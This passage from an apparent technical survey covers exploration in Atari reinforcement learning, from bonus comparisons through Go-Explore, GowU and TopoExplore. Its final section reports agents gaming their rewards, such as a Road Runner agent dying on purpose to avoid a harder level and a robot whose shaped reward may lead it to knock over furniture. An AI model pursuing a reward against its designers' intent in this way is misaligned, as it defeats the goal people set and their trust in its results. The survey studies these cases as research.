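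Agent57's result shows that an agent with one set of settings can reach the distant rewards in every game in the set if it has directed exploration and an enormous amount of training. It does not show how much of the gain came from the bonus, because Agent57 also had a recurrent memory, hundreds of parallel copies of the game and a much longer training run than its predecessors.

### The same learner with different bonuses

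By 2021, nearly every new bonus had come with a new learning algorithm, a new network or more training. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) kept these fixed and changed only the exploration method. They trained one version of Rainbow for 200 million frames with sticky actions and averaged five runs for each game. They compared plain epsilon-greedy, Noisy Nets, RND, pseudo-counts from two density models, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards errors in predicting the next screen's features. As was standard practice, they tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and then ran it unchanged on 60 games.

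The table gives their average scores for the seven sparse-reward games and three easy ones. The pseudo-counts come from the 2016 density model.

| Game | Epsilon-greedy | Noisy Nets | Pseudo-counts | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 2,435 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 5,199 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,646 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,555 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 4,340 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 19,422 |
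| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,338 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,246 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 3,025 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 1,684 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −15.7 | −6.5 | −35.9 | −1.8 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Asterix (easy) | 17,337 | 42,993 | 14,856 | 17,287 | 18,773 |
| Space Invaders (easy) | 4,172 | 9,719 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 3,232 |
| Up and Down (easy) | 38,976 | 43,346 | 14,959 | 24,751 | 22,559 |

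On Montezuma's Revenge, the two strongest bonuses scored more than 4,000 points above epsilon-greedy. On the other six sparse-reward games, no bonus gave a clear improvement, and on Gravitar epsilon-greedy scored well above all of them. Across all 60 games, RND finished above epsilon-greedy on 25, below it on 34 and tied on one, often by small margins. The 2016 pseudo-counts finished above it on 18, below it on 41 and tied on one. Some losses were large. RND scored 2,675 on Chopper Command against 12,578 for epsilon-greedy, and ICM scored 32 on Enduro against 2,153.

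A bonus can hurt performance in an easy game because it changes what the agent is maximising. If the game already gives reward every few seconds, extra reward for unusual screens can only draw the agent away from the best play. Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have caused the harm by setting the bonus too high, so Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned the pseudo-counts and RND on five other games (Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout). Scores on those five games improved, but on the remaining easy games the bonuses still did no better than epsilon-greedy.

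Longer training did not help either. When the team extended the runs to a billion frames, scores on the easy games kept rising, but scores on most of the hard ones levelled off or fell, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge. The team suggests that a bonus may shrink to almost nothing once the agent stops finding new places. By that point the agents also took random actions in only 1% of decisions, which would leave very little exploration of any kind.

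#### Bonus or architecture

Ali Taïga and colleagues concluded that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may owe more to changes in architecture than to better exploration. Their results support a narrower claim. With the same learner, having a bonus made a big difference on that game, but choosing the 2016 bonus or the 2018 one made almost no difference. The older bonus, pseudo-counts, did benefit from a better learner. With Rainbow, it scored 5,119 after 100 million frames, compared with 3,439 in the original study, although the two were about level at 50 million frames.

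The evidence that a better learner raises scores is stronger on the other hard games. DQN scored 55 on Venture and 70 on Private Eye after 200 million frames with sticky actions, while Rainbow with the same kind of random exploration reached 1,592 and 26,039. These games were classed as hard because DQN could not find a good policy for them, and Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that stronger agents can. On Private Eye, the epsilon-greedy agent averaged 128 points at 50 million frames and 12,285 at 100 million, so chance discoveries were enough to raise its score once the learner could use them.

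One likely reason is prioritised replay, which Rainbow uses to train more often on surprising experiences. A value-based agent that finds a treasure once can then train on that experience many times, whereas PPO trains briefly on each batch of play and discards it. This may explain why RND raised PPO's score on Venture from 0 to 1,859 but made no difference to Rainbow's. For a policy-gradient agent without a replay memory, the comparison by Burda and colleagues is more relevant, and the bonus did better in three of its six games.

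The critique has a weakness in its treatment of RND. In the 2019 workshop version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that they used RND's bonus without the other techniques its inventors had found critical, such as the treatment of the two reward streams. They expected those techniques to help the other bonuses too, but left testing this to future work. Their training budget was also about a tenth of the original. A fair reading is that RND's bonus by itself does not improve a strong value-based agent on most games within 200 million frames.

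Never Give Up and Agent57 address some of the same difficulties, though neither was a reply to the critique. A policy with β = 0 cannot lose points by chasing novelty, and choosing policies by their game score limits the damage on easy games. But training used hundreds of times more than 200 million frames.

### Paying for progress

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) addresses the problem of random screens by rewarding the agent for improvement in its predictions. Its method, learning progress monitoring, uses two networks. The first predicts the next screen from the current screen and action, and the method records the logarithm of its error. The second learns to estimate what that error was before the first network's latest round of training. The bonus is the old error minus the new one.

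If a round of training lowers the log error in an unexplored room from 2 to 1, the agent earns a bonus of 1 for going there. In front of a television showing static, the log error might be 3 both before and after training, so the bonus is zero even though the predictions are poor. The bonus is also zero in a room the agent knows thoroughly, because the error there is low and steady.

Hou and colleagues added noise to several environments to test this. In one, a version of the standard Mountain Car task, an extra control froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited:

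| Bonus | Bins visited, no noise | Bins visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least when noise was added, but two of the other bonuses explored more without it. The last method in the table collapsed under noise. It uses only the parts of the screen that relate to the agent's own actions, which protects it from distractions like passing traffic. In this test, the agent's own action switched the noise on, so the filter probably let it through. Learning progress showed the same pattern in a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, where it came first under both kinds of noise and slightly behind another method without noise.

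On Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues report that learning progress produced a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. The bonus faded as the agent finished exploring the area it knew, then jumped when it reached a new region. This is a promising sign of faster discovery, but it covers only early training and gives little indication of how far the agent would eventually get. Never Give Up scored nothing in their comparison, but this is weak evidence because they had to rebuild that agent themselves and ran it for 50 million steps, a tiny part of the original training length.

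### Retrying without a bonus

Some recent work on policy gradients tries to design objectives that lead to exploration on their own. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) observe that exploring makes sense only for an agent that will get another try. So they score a policy by the best result it would achieve in M attempts, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about each action's value.

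Take two levers, exactly one of which pays 1 point, with a 75% chance that it is the right-hand one. Under the usual objective, the best policy always pulls the right-hand lever and expects 0.75. Suppose instead that the agent may pull twice and keep the better result, and that each pull goes right with probability p. It then expects

0.75·(1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.25·(1 − p²),

which is highest at p = 0.75, where it equals 0.8125. The best policy is now random, because pulling the same lever twice gains nothing.

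In a long game, the agent cannot usually go back and repeat a decision, so Nishimori and colleagues replace the extra attempts with a second network's estimates of what each available action is worth. Their update replaces the usual policy-gradient term, the return minus a baseline, with the amount by which the return is likely to beat the best of the other M − 1 draws, or zero if it does not beat them. An action therefore gains probability only to the extent that it improves on what the policy would probably have found anyway. The formula also works when M is not a whole number, and values between 1.2 and 1.4 worked best.

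They built the update into PPO and trained it without an entropy bonus or a novelty bonus. On four simplified Atari games, with 10 million steps and ten runs per game, it beat the versions of PPO that had either bonus, and its policy stayed more random than that of PPO with an entropy bonus. They also ran a billion steps on Craftax, a large survival game where the player must gather resources, make tools and fight. The new method earned 11.87% of the maximum reward, while PPO earned 9.31% with no bonus, 11.66% with an entropy bonus and 11.68% with both entropy and RND. The method therefore matches but does not clearly beat a well-tuned entropy bonus on Craftax. Adding RND to the entropy bonus made almost no difference there, in line with what Ali Taïga and colleagues found on most Atari games.

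Retrying is closer to undirected exploration than the other methods here. It keeps no record of places visited, and Nishimori and colleagues say the behaviour they observed looked more like randomness in individual actions than coordinated information-gathering. A policy that stays random for longer has more chances to find a reward a few decisions away, but its odds of reaching a reward that requires a long, exact sequence of actions still shrink exponentially with the sequence's length.

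### Wayfarer and learned manoeuvres

An agent that can choose a whole manoeuvre, called an option, as a single decision avoids much of the backtracking of a random walk. Several methods have tried to learn options, though in earlier systems designers often supplied them or the goals behind them. Wayfarer, the 2026 agent by Lintunen and Machado, learns options from the screens alone while it plays.

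Three networks train at the same time on the same stream of play. The first learns features, which are numbers computed from the screen that change slowly as the agent moves but differ widely across all its experience. In a game with two rooms joined by a narrow door, one feature might stay near −1 in the left room and near +1 in the right, because the agent seldom passes between them. The network is also trained to predict which action the agent took between two screens, much as in Never Give Up, to keep the features from tracking a countdown timer or passing traffic.

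The second network learns two manoeuvres for each feature. At each step, one is rewarded by the increase in the feature's value and the other by the decrease. In the two-room example, the first manoeuvre is to go through the door to the right and the second is to come back, which are the moves that random play makes least often.

The third network chooses what to do and learns only from the game's reward. It can select a single joystick action or a whole manoeuvre, which then runs until it stops at random. While a manoeuvre runs, the network also learns about the individual actions inside it. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent relied heavily on manoeuvres just after entering a new room and shifted to single actions as the room became familiar. Wayfarer's internal reward therefore shapes the manoeuvres without changing the agent's overall objective. This removes one source of the harm that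 novelty bonuses did on easy games.

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten difficult Atari games that the Agent57 group had singled out, with sticky actions, five runs per game and 200 million frames. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human score is 1, Wayfarer's median was 0.69 and its mean 0.54. It beat Rainbow and a related value-based agent, and roughly matched DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains inside it. Among these agents, Wayfarer scored highest on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, though it was below the human score on the first two.

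To isolate the effect of the manoeuvres, they also trained a version without them for 100 million frames. The full agent's median score was 2.5 times as high, but its mean was only 1.2 times as high, so the benefit was concentrated in some of the games. A version that used manoeuvres only for occasional random exploration did about as well as the full agent on the hardest games to explore, but worse overall.

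The agent learned the manoeuvres early, and they covered long distances. In Private Eye, after 12 million frames, or 6% of the training run, it had learned one that reached the gun, about 600 correct decisions away. In Montezuma's Revenge, manoeuvres it learned when it had seen only the first room also worked in later rooms, where it could climb down ladders, use ropes and avoid skulls with them without further training. Such manoeuvres shorten the distance to rewards the agent has not yet found.

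No agent in the comparison, including Wayfarer, finished Pitfall! with a positive score. After a fifth of its training, Wayfarer had manoeuvres for crossing a deadly pool, leaping over holes and travelling underground. But a manoeuvre that keeps the player alive earns nothing unless it ends at a treasure, and the main network learns only from the treasure.

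## Return first, then explore: resets and archives, 2016 to 2026

An agent with a novelty bonus still begins each game on the opening screen and has to play its way back to the edge of the area it knows before it can explore further. In Montezuma's Revenge, the trip back soon takes hundreds of decisions. An emulator lets the agent skip it, because a program can save a copy of the console's memory at any moment and load it later. This reset immediately returns Joe to a distant room with the same keys and score. From 2016, researchers used resets to start agents from positions a human had reached, and later to let a search collect its own starting positions.

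### Positions from a human game

Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 positions from a human player's game and trained DQN for 50 million frames. Whenever an episode ended, they loaded one of these positions at random instead of the opening screen. They expected at least some positions to be close enough to a reward for epsilon-greedy to reach it, and the agent to extend its range from there.

They also tested the agent from 100 human positions that it had not trained on. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 379 points, against 177 for random play from the same positions. On Private Eye it averaged 1,264, against −41 for random play. These scores are not comparable with scores from the opening screen, since an agent that starts beside a jewel skips most of the work of reaching it. The gain on Montezuma's Revenge was small partly because most of the saved positions had no reward nearby, so the agent still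 had to explore to find one.

In a second experiment, Hosu and Rebedea kept the usual starting point and drew half of every training batch from 5.5 hours of recorded human play. The agent's average score was 218. It trained for only 15 million frames, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that starting near a reward helped more than seeing how a human had reached one.

Hosu and Rebedea expected the objection that a human had done the exploring. They replied that the positions give the agent no understanding of the game, and that human players bring common sense about ladders and keys that an agent lacks. The reply is fair, but the agent still did not find the distant rooms by itself.

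### Learning a route from the end

Salimans and Chen kept the resets in 2018 but put the starting points in order. They recorded a single game of Montezuma's Revenge with a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes, and reached 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. They then trained PPO as follows:

1. Start every episode just before the end of the recording.
2. Let 1,024 copies of the agent play from there, and count how many score at least as much as the human did from the same point.
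3. When a fifth of them succeed, move the starting point a little earlier, and continue until it reaches the opening screen.

The agent is rewarded only for the game score, not for copying the human's moves. In the first room it begins directly in front of the key and needs one jump. Later it begins halfway up the ladder to the key, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. At every stage it already knows the rest of the route, so it has to discover only a few new decisions. On the cliff walk, this avoids exponential search time. The agent has N states to learn, and each takes on the order of N steps, so the total grows with N². Hosu and Rebedea had used their starting positions in no particular order, but Salimans and Chen found that moving the start backwards gradually was vital for getting any benefit from a demonstration.

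The trained agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the recording. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that had reappeared after a delay, which Salimans and Chen had not known could happen in the game. Training used about 50 billion frames, equivalent to 26 years of play, and took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. Salimans and Chen could not afford to repeat the run, so they could not measure how reliably the method works.

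The score also depended on test conditions close to those of training. With sticky actions, the agent averaged about 10,000 points, and with 1% of its actions chosen at random, it averaged 8,400. These scores are still about twice the human average, but roughly what RND reached with sticky actions and no demonstration.

The method failed on Gravitar and Pitfall!. An agent that starts early in a recording almost never reaches exactly the later positions it practised from, so it has to treat similar positions alike. Salimans and Chen suspected that this was harder in games where the picture is hard to read, and they had trouble playing these two themselves at the agent's resolution. The entropy bonus was also hard to set, because a policy that was too random made too many mistakes over a long game to match the human score, while one that was too predictable stopped trying alternatives. They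 found no setting for either game that worked all the way back to the start.

### Detachment and derailment

The backward algorithm needs someone to play the game first. In 2018, a team at Uber AI Labs announced a method that produces its own demonstrations. The team's paper, *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), begins by attributing the stalled progress of novelty bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! to two faults, which it calls detachment and derailment.

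Detachment happens because novelty bonuses fade, a problem that *Never Give Up* addressed a year later. Suppose an agent starts each game between two mazes. The bonus leads it halfway through the western maze, and then a few chance moves take it into the eastern one, where everything is new. By the time it has explored the whole eastern maze, the path to the unexplored half of the western one no longer gives a bonus, so the agent has no incentive to return, and the network has probably forgotten the route. Restoring the bonus slowly over time might only repeat the cycle. A replay memory could preserve the route, but it would have to be very large.

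Derailment happens on the way back to a promising place. An agent needs random actions to discover anything new, but those actions can also knock it off a route it has already learned. If a single random action ruins the attempt and 1% of decisions are random, the agent completes a route of 100 decisions 37% of the time and a route of 500 decisions 0.7% of the time. With 10% random decisions, it completes the shorter route about once in 38,000 attempts. Reducing the randomness gets the agent back to the frontier but leaves it with little new to try there.

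Go-Explore separates the two activities. It returns to a known place with no randomness at all, and behaves randomly only after it gets there.

### Cells, the archive and 100 random actions

Go-Explore works in two phases, and the first, exploration, trains no neural network. The program keeps an archive of the places it has reached. For each place it stores a copy of the emulator's state, the score, and the sequence of actions that led there. Starting with only the opening position, it repeats four steps:

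1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring those that have come up rarely.
2. Load the stored state.
3. Play 100 random actions from there.
4. Add every new place to the archive. If the program has reached a known place by a better route, with a higher score or fewer moves, replace the stored one.

Step 4 needs a rule for when two screens show the same place. If every distinct image counted as new, the archive would fill with copies of one room that differ only in where the skull is. Go-Explore groups similar screens into cells. The 2019 version shrank each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey, and put screens that then looked identical in the same cell. Ecoffet and colleagues picked those values by trying many combinations.

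The later version, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, published in *Nature*, picks the sizes by itself while it plays. At intervals it tries different widths, heights and numbers of shades on a sample of recent screens, and scores each combination by

O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1).

Here n is the number of cells the combination produces and T is the target number. H is the entropy of the distribution of screens over cells, divided by its maximum, so it equals 1 when every cell holds equally many screens and is close to 0 when nearly all of them fall into one. A combination that produces T evenly filled cells scores 1, and one that produces 4T evenly filled cells scores 0.5.

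The program chooses cells using a weight of 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier rounds of exploration that passed through the cell. A cell that no round has revisited has a weight of 1, and one that 99 rounds have crossed has a weight of 0.1, so the program is a tenth as likely to pick it. The pseudo-count bonus of 2016 used nearly the same formula, but as a reward that a network had to learn to pursue. Go-Explore uses the number directly to decide where to start. Because the weight never falls to zero and the program keeps its stored states, it can still return to the frontier in the western maze.

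The program repeats its previous action with probability 0.95 and otherwise draws a new one at random, so 100 decisions include only about six separate choices. Joe therefore tends to run the length of a platform or climb a whole ladder instead of jittering on the spot. The way the program picks actions does not favor doors or keys, and it does not improve from one round to the next.

Random play gets much further when it can save its progress. In the earlier example, an agent with a one in three chance of being right at each decision needed 3.5 billion attempts, on average, to make 20 right decisions in a row. If the agent stores its position after every five right decisions and restarts from there, each block of five takes an average of 3^5 = 243 attempts, and all four blocks take 972. If it has to pick its restart point at random from 1,000 stored positions, only one of which is useful,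 the total rises to 972,000 attempts, still about 3,600 times fewer than without the archive.

This saving depends on how the cells group game states. If five right decisions leave Joe in the same cell as before, the archive records no progress and the next round starts from the old position.

### From a found route to a trained agent

Go-Explore's first phase, like the Brute, produces a list of actions that works only if the emulator responds exactly as before. A single delayed jump would make it fail. The second phase, called robustification, therefore trains a neural network with the backward algorithm. It uses routes from the first phase in place of the human recording, and sticky actions are switched on during training.

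The 2021 version supplied ten routes from ten separate searches, so the network could follow the best one and still learn from the others. It scaled each game's rewards based on the sizes found during the search, instead of keeping only their signs. In the version with simple cells, the search ran for 2 billion frames and the training for 10 billion on most games.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested hand-made cells. For Montezuma's Revenge, they defined a cell by Joe's position, the room, the level, the keys he held, and the rooms those keys came from. For Pitfall!, they used only the position and the room. Small hand-written programs extracted these facts from the picture. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also used knowledge of the game to choose which cell to return to. They gave extra weight to positions with unvisited neighbours and to those with the most keys, and cut the weight to a tenth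 for every level below the highest one reached.

| Go-Explore (2021) | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cells, best route found | 24,758 | 6,945 |
| Simple cells, after training | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Hand-made cells, after training | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Hand-made cells, return by a trained policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |

With simple cells, Go-Explore scored nearly four times the best earlier result of 11,618 on Montezuma's Revenge under sticky actions. On Pitfall!, it scored just above the human average, while no earlier agent had scored any points under the same test. The networks trained on the routes it found take only the screen as input, even when the search used hand-made cells.

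The 2019 version had already scored 43,763 on Montezuma's Revenge with simple cells. With hand-made cells, it averaged 666,474 on that game and 59,494 on Pitfall!, which has a maximum score of 112,000. Its best run on Montezuma's Revenge completed 1,441 levels and scored over 18 million points.

Scores in the hundreds of thousands on Montezuma's Revenge are weak evidence of exploration. The game has three distinct levels and then repeats the last one, so an agent that can reliably finish the third level can keep collecting points until the test ends. In 2021 the test limit was 400,000 frames. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed it, one agent often passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of play. The search with hand-made cells reached the end of level three in Montezuma's Revenge and found all 255 rooms of Pitfall!, which is better evidence of exploration.

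The 2021 version beat the average human on all eleven games that its designers classed as hard to explore or still unsolved. These included Gravitar and Pitfall!, where Salimans and Chen had failed with a human recording. But the trained agent did not always score as well as the best route the search had found. On Gravitar, the route scored 13,385 and the agent 7,588.

#### Evidence for the diagnosis

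Go-Explore's high scores alone do not show that detachment and derailment held earlier agents back, because it differs from those agents in many ways. A test on a simulated robot arm comes closer to showing this. The arm had to pick up an object and place it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and it earned a reward only for success. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues then gave PPO a count-based novelty bonus that used the same cells as Go-Explore. This version also found no reward in 2 billion frames, and it never learned to grasp the object reliably, although it received the bonus for touching the object.

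Go-Explore's search found successful routes to all four shelves with 20 million frames per run, and 99% of the agents trained on those routes learned the task. Both methods divided the world into the same cells, so the cells cannot explain the difference. However, the result does not separate derailment from detachment, or show how much of the gain came from loading saved states without using frames to reach them again.

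### Returning by playing

In the last version, the agent must return to a chosen cell by playing the game. Ecoffet and colleagues used PPO to train one network that receives both the screen and a target cell. Giving the network only a distant target did not work well in early trials, so the program gives it the cells along the best known route one at a time. The agent earns 1 point for each cell it reaches on the route and 3 for the last. It may skip ahead by up to nine cells, so it does not have to copy the route exactly.

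An agent can get stuck when its trained network gives too much probability to a wrong action. The program tracks how long the agent takes to reach the next cell. If the agent is late by t decisions, the program divides the scores that determine its action probabilities by 1 + (t/100)². This makes its actions more random only where it has failed to get through. At 100 decisions late, the divisor is 2, and a 99% probability for one of two actions drops to 91%.

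After the agent reaches the chosen cell, a coin flip decides how it explores. It either takes random actions, as before, or uses the network to pursue new targets set by the program, sometimes a neighbouring cell outside the archive. The two methods worked equally well at the start of training. By the end, the network's attempts had found about four times as many new cells as the random actions, because the network had learned to cross obstacles that random play has to solve afresh each time.

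This version scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall!, and both scores were still rising when the runs ended. The version with resets scored far more. Some difference was expected, because an agent without resets has to play its way back to the frontier. If the frontier is 1,000 decisions from the start and the agent makes 100 exploratory decisions there, the return takes up 91% of its play. The return is still useful, since the agent found about twice as many new cells on the way to the frontier as it did with random actions after arriving.

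### The objections of 2018

The first announcement of Go-Explore started a debate about whether its scores should be compared with those of ordinary agents. Critics objected to its use of a deterministic emulator, resets and hand-made cells.

A search in a deterministic emulator can succeed by finding one lucky sequence of actions. Ecoffet and colleagues argued in 2019 that a benchmark should require randomness in testing but may allow a deterministic game in training. Their trained agents were tested with sticky actions, so they could not have earned their scores with memorised sequences. Only the scores of the best routes found come from fixed sequences. The argument is weaker for the search itself, because in a world that never repeats exactly, a lucky sequence might lead to a place that no policy can reach reliably, and the search could not detect this. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged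 this problem in 2021 and said that it had not been a major obstacle in their experiments.

Critics of resets objected that most real environments do not allow them. Go-Explore's designers replied that engineers already train robots in simulators, which can save and restore states, and that the finished policy needs no resets. This supports the method as a tool, but the comparison with novelty bonuses is still uneven. RND had to play from the opening screen to the frontier in every game, and those frames counted towards its total, while Go-Explore's search could restore a saved state at the frontier without playing any frames to reach it.

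The designers used hand-made cells to build in their knowledge of which facts about the game mattered. They considered the ability to use such knowledge a strength, but also published the simple-cell scores for readers who disagreed. On Montezuma's Revenge, the trained agent scored about 40 times as much with hand-made cells as with simple ones, and on Pitfall! about 15 times as much.

Together, the 2021 results answer every objection, but no single result answers all of them. The agent that returned by its own play used hand-made cells, and the agents with simple cells came from a search that used resets in a deterministic emulator.

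### Searching with particles

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, removed the cells and the deterministic emulator but kept the resets. Their method, GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty), moves a population of 128 copies of the game, called particles, through the game together. The particles form four groups of 32. On Montezuma's Revenge, each group repeats this round:

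1. Each particle picks one random action and holds it for 5 to 15 decisions, except that in one decision out of five it takes some other random action. It stops early if it scores or loses a life.
2. The program finds the surviving particles with the highest score. If several are level, it picks the one whose screen has the largest RND error, which means the least familiar one. This particle is the winner.
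3. Every particle that lost a life restarts from the winner's position. The other survivors carry on from where they are.

After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's position. If all 32 particles lose a life in the same round, the program takes them back one to three saved positions. If a group's best score is lower than another group's, it also jumps to the best position found by any group.

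The particles learn nothing, and their actions are even cruder than Go-Explore's. The RND error doesn't affect which buttons a particle presses. It is used only after the fact, to select which of the random attempts the others continue from. GowU therefore directs exploration only through its choice of starting points, and it shows how far random actions can get when a record of the past is used to select which lucky results to keep.

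#### Why cloning the survivors helps

The idea comes from Go-With-The-Winners, a 1994 algorithm by Aldous and Vazirani. Mhammedi and Cohan illustrate it with a branching maze. At each junction, one way stays on the correct path and the other enters a trap. Inside the traps, four out of six exits are dead ends. A single random walker has to choose correctly D times in a row, which happens with probability 2^(−D).

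Now send in a large population and replace each particle that hits a dead end with a copy of a random survivor. Let x be the fraction on the correct path. At the next step, half of these stay on the path and half enter a trap, but all of them survive. Of the particles already in traps, only a third survive. The survivors make up x + (1 − x)/3 = (1 + 2x)/3 of the population, so the new fraction on the correct path is

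x′ = (x/2) / ((1 + 2x)/3) = 3x / (2(1 + 2x)).

The fraction of particles on the correct path starts at 1, falls to 1/2, 3/8 and 9/28, and levels off at 1/4, however long the maze is. The number of particles needed grows only with the logarithm of the maze's length.

The calculation works because wrong turns kill particles. If wrong turns were safe, the fraction of particles on the correct path would halve at every junction, and about one of 128 would still be on it after seven junctions. Montezuma's Revenge has many safe places that lead nowhere, such as rooms Joe has already emptied. Deaths don't show which direction is right there, so the program needs another way to choose among the survivors.

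Mhammedi and Cohan tested this by choosing the winner at random from the survivors. In eight runs on Montezuma's Revenge, the search never completed the first level. Taken literally, their description means that the random choice ignored the score as well as the RND error, so the missing uncertainty signal may not be the only cause of the failure. But the score changes so rarely in this game that the survivors are usually tied, and familiarity has to break the tie.

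#### What GowU scored

Mhammedi and Cohan ran the search 100 times on each game with sticky actions, for 400 million frames on Montezuma's Revenge and 600 million on Pitfall! and Venture. They then trained networks on the best routes with their own version of the backward algorithm. The table compares these scores with those of Go-Explore with simple cells and two agents that use novelty bonuses, RND and MEME (the successor to Agent57).

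| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| Go-Explore, simple cells, after training | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| GowU, best route found | 98,249 | 54,440 | 5,012 |
| GowU, after training | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, GowU's search took about 11 hours, used a fifth as many frames as Go-Explore's simple-cell search, and found routes worth about four times as many points. It ran with sticky actions, which weakens the objection that this kind of exploration depends on a deterministic game. But it still loads exact copies of earlier states, so the objection to resets remains.

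Learning to reliably follow a route to a distant reward took 15 to 20 billion frames of training per game, around 40 times as many as the search that found the route.

Mhammedi and Cohan describe GowU as free of domain knowledge, but they made some adjustments for each game. On Pitfall!, they counted any loss of points as a death and froze the game's 20-minute clock during the search by writing to the emulator's memory. On Montezuma's Revenge, they counted triggering one newly found scoring bug as a death. These adjustments are much smaller than hand-made cells, which describe the whole map, but they slightly favor GowU in the comparison with Go-Explore's simple cells.

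The rule for Pitfall! also gets around the penalties that teach a policy-gradient agent to stay put. GowU discards losing attempts and continues from one that did not lose, so the losses never build up and discourage exploration.

GowU deletes a saved position once no particle is there or descends from it, so it can permanently lose a promising frontier that Go-Explore's archive would keep. Mhammedi and Cohan designed it for tasks where progress remains possible from any surviving position that is not already doomed. Montezuma's Revenge fits this assumption better than it might seem. Ranking by score pushes the search to open doors early and use up keys, and a search that always followed the highest score could get stuck if used keys never came back. But the key in the first room returns after a while, and some of the best trained agents waited beside that room to collect it again.

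### Looking for holes in the map

Go-Explore picks cells one at a time, mostly by how often the search has visited them. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) added a signal based on the shape of the whole archive. If the visited cells form a ring around an unvisited area, there may be a door in the ring. The program finds such holes with homology, a branch of mathematics that counts the holes in a shape, and gives extra weight to the visited cells on the rim. The weight grows with the size of the hole and shrinks for each rim cell that the search tries without getting in. When no attempts remain for any rim cell, the program marks the hole as sealed.

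TopoExplore is otherwise the same as Go-Explore, so the comparison isolates the new term. On 189 test worlds with chambers, mazes and dead ends, TopoExplore found the goal in 167 and Go-Explore in 152. Where both found it, TopoExplore needed a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore 186,000. PPO found the goal in 3 worlds and PPO with RND in 4. Carlson also built the test worlds, which vary the kind of structure the new term detects, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

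The method had little to detect in Montezuma's Revenge. Carlson used hand-made cells and 60 million frames per run. Because the holes inside a room are only walls and platforms, he also applied the method to a map of the rooms. In 7 of 100 runs, the search visited all the rooms around an unvisited one before entering it. The new term then directed 33% to 45% of the restarts to the surrounding rooms. In five of six cases with the same enclosed room, the search entered it between 186,000 and 853,000 frames sooner than a matching run without the term.

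The plain version of TopoExplore did not improve on Go-Explore's final scores. Over 50 shared random seeds, its median was 27,500 points and Go-Explore's was 30,000, a difference well within chance. A variant that also favoured cells next to doors, or cells where the agent held a key, scored a median of 36,000 against 31,400 over 200 seeds. According to Carlson's logs, that gain came mostly from the preference for doors and keys. He did not test that preference in Go-Explore without the homology term.

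TopoExplore also plays random actions after each restart, and Carlson suggests replacing them with a learned policy. Ecoffet and colleagues' network found four times as many new cells as random actions did, which suggests that on Montezuma's Revenge a learned policy would help more than a better choice of starting cell.

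## Unintended ways to score that Atari agents found

Researchers have recorded a handful of exploits in Atari games. Agents that explored only at random found the few that are close to ordinary play. Almost all the exploits further from ordinary play come from Montezuma's Revenge, where agents found them with the help of a human demonstration or a directed search.

### Exploits close to ordinary play

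Kung-Fu Master is one of the score-exploit games in the 2016 classification by Bellemare and colleagues. The player has to fight his way up through a temple to free a captive. Attackers keep arriving, and each one he knocks down adds points, so an agent can score well without getting near the captive.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues reported in *Trial without Error* (2017) that a Road Runner agent learned to get itself killed at the end of the first level, which kept it out of the harder second one. Finding this strategy took no special exploration, because an untrained agent dies constantly and in many different places, and only has to learn which deaths lead to a higher score.

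Similarly, Ecoffet and colleagues wrote in 2019 that agents that learn to avoid the penalties in Pitfall! end up standing completely still or moving back and forth near the start. This earns no points, so it is hardly an exploit, but the agents are still ignoring the aim of the game.

Researchers can create new exploits of this kind when they add rewards for progress toward a goal. Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) gave the example of a household robot heading to a coffee machine. A single reward on arrival is hard to find by chance, but a reward for getting closer may teach the robot to knock over furniture or drive into a dead end. Novelty bonuses have the same weakness. Agents trained with them often jump needlessly, because some positions are reachable only in mid-air and each one gives a small bonus.

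### A key that came back

In 2018, Salimans and Chen trained an agent on a human recording of Montezuma's Revenge. The agent outscored the recording, partly by using a key that had reappeared after a delay. It could do this because the training rewarded only the score and did not require it to follow the recorded route.

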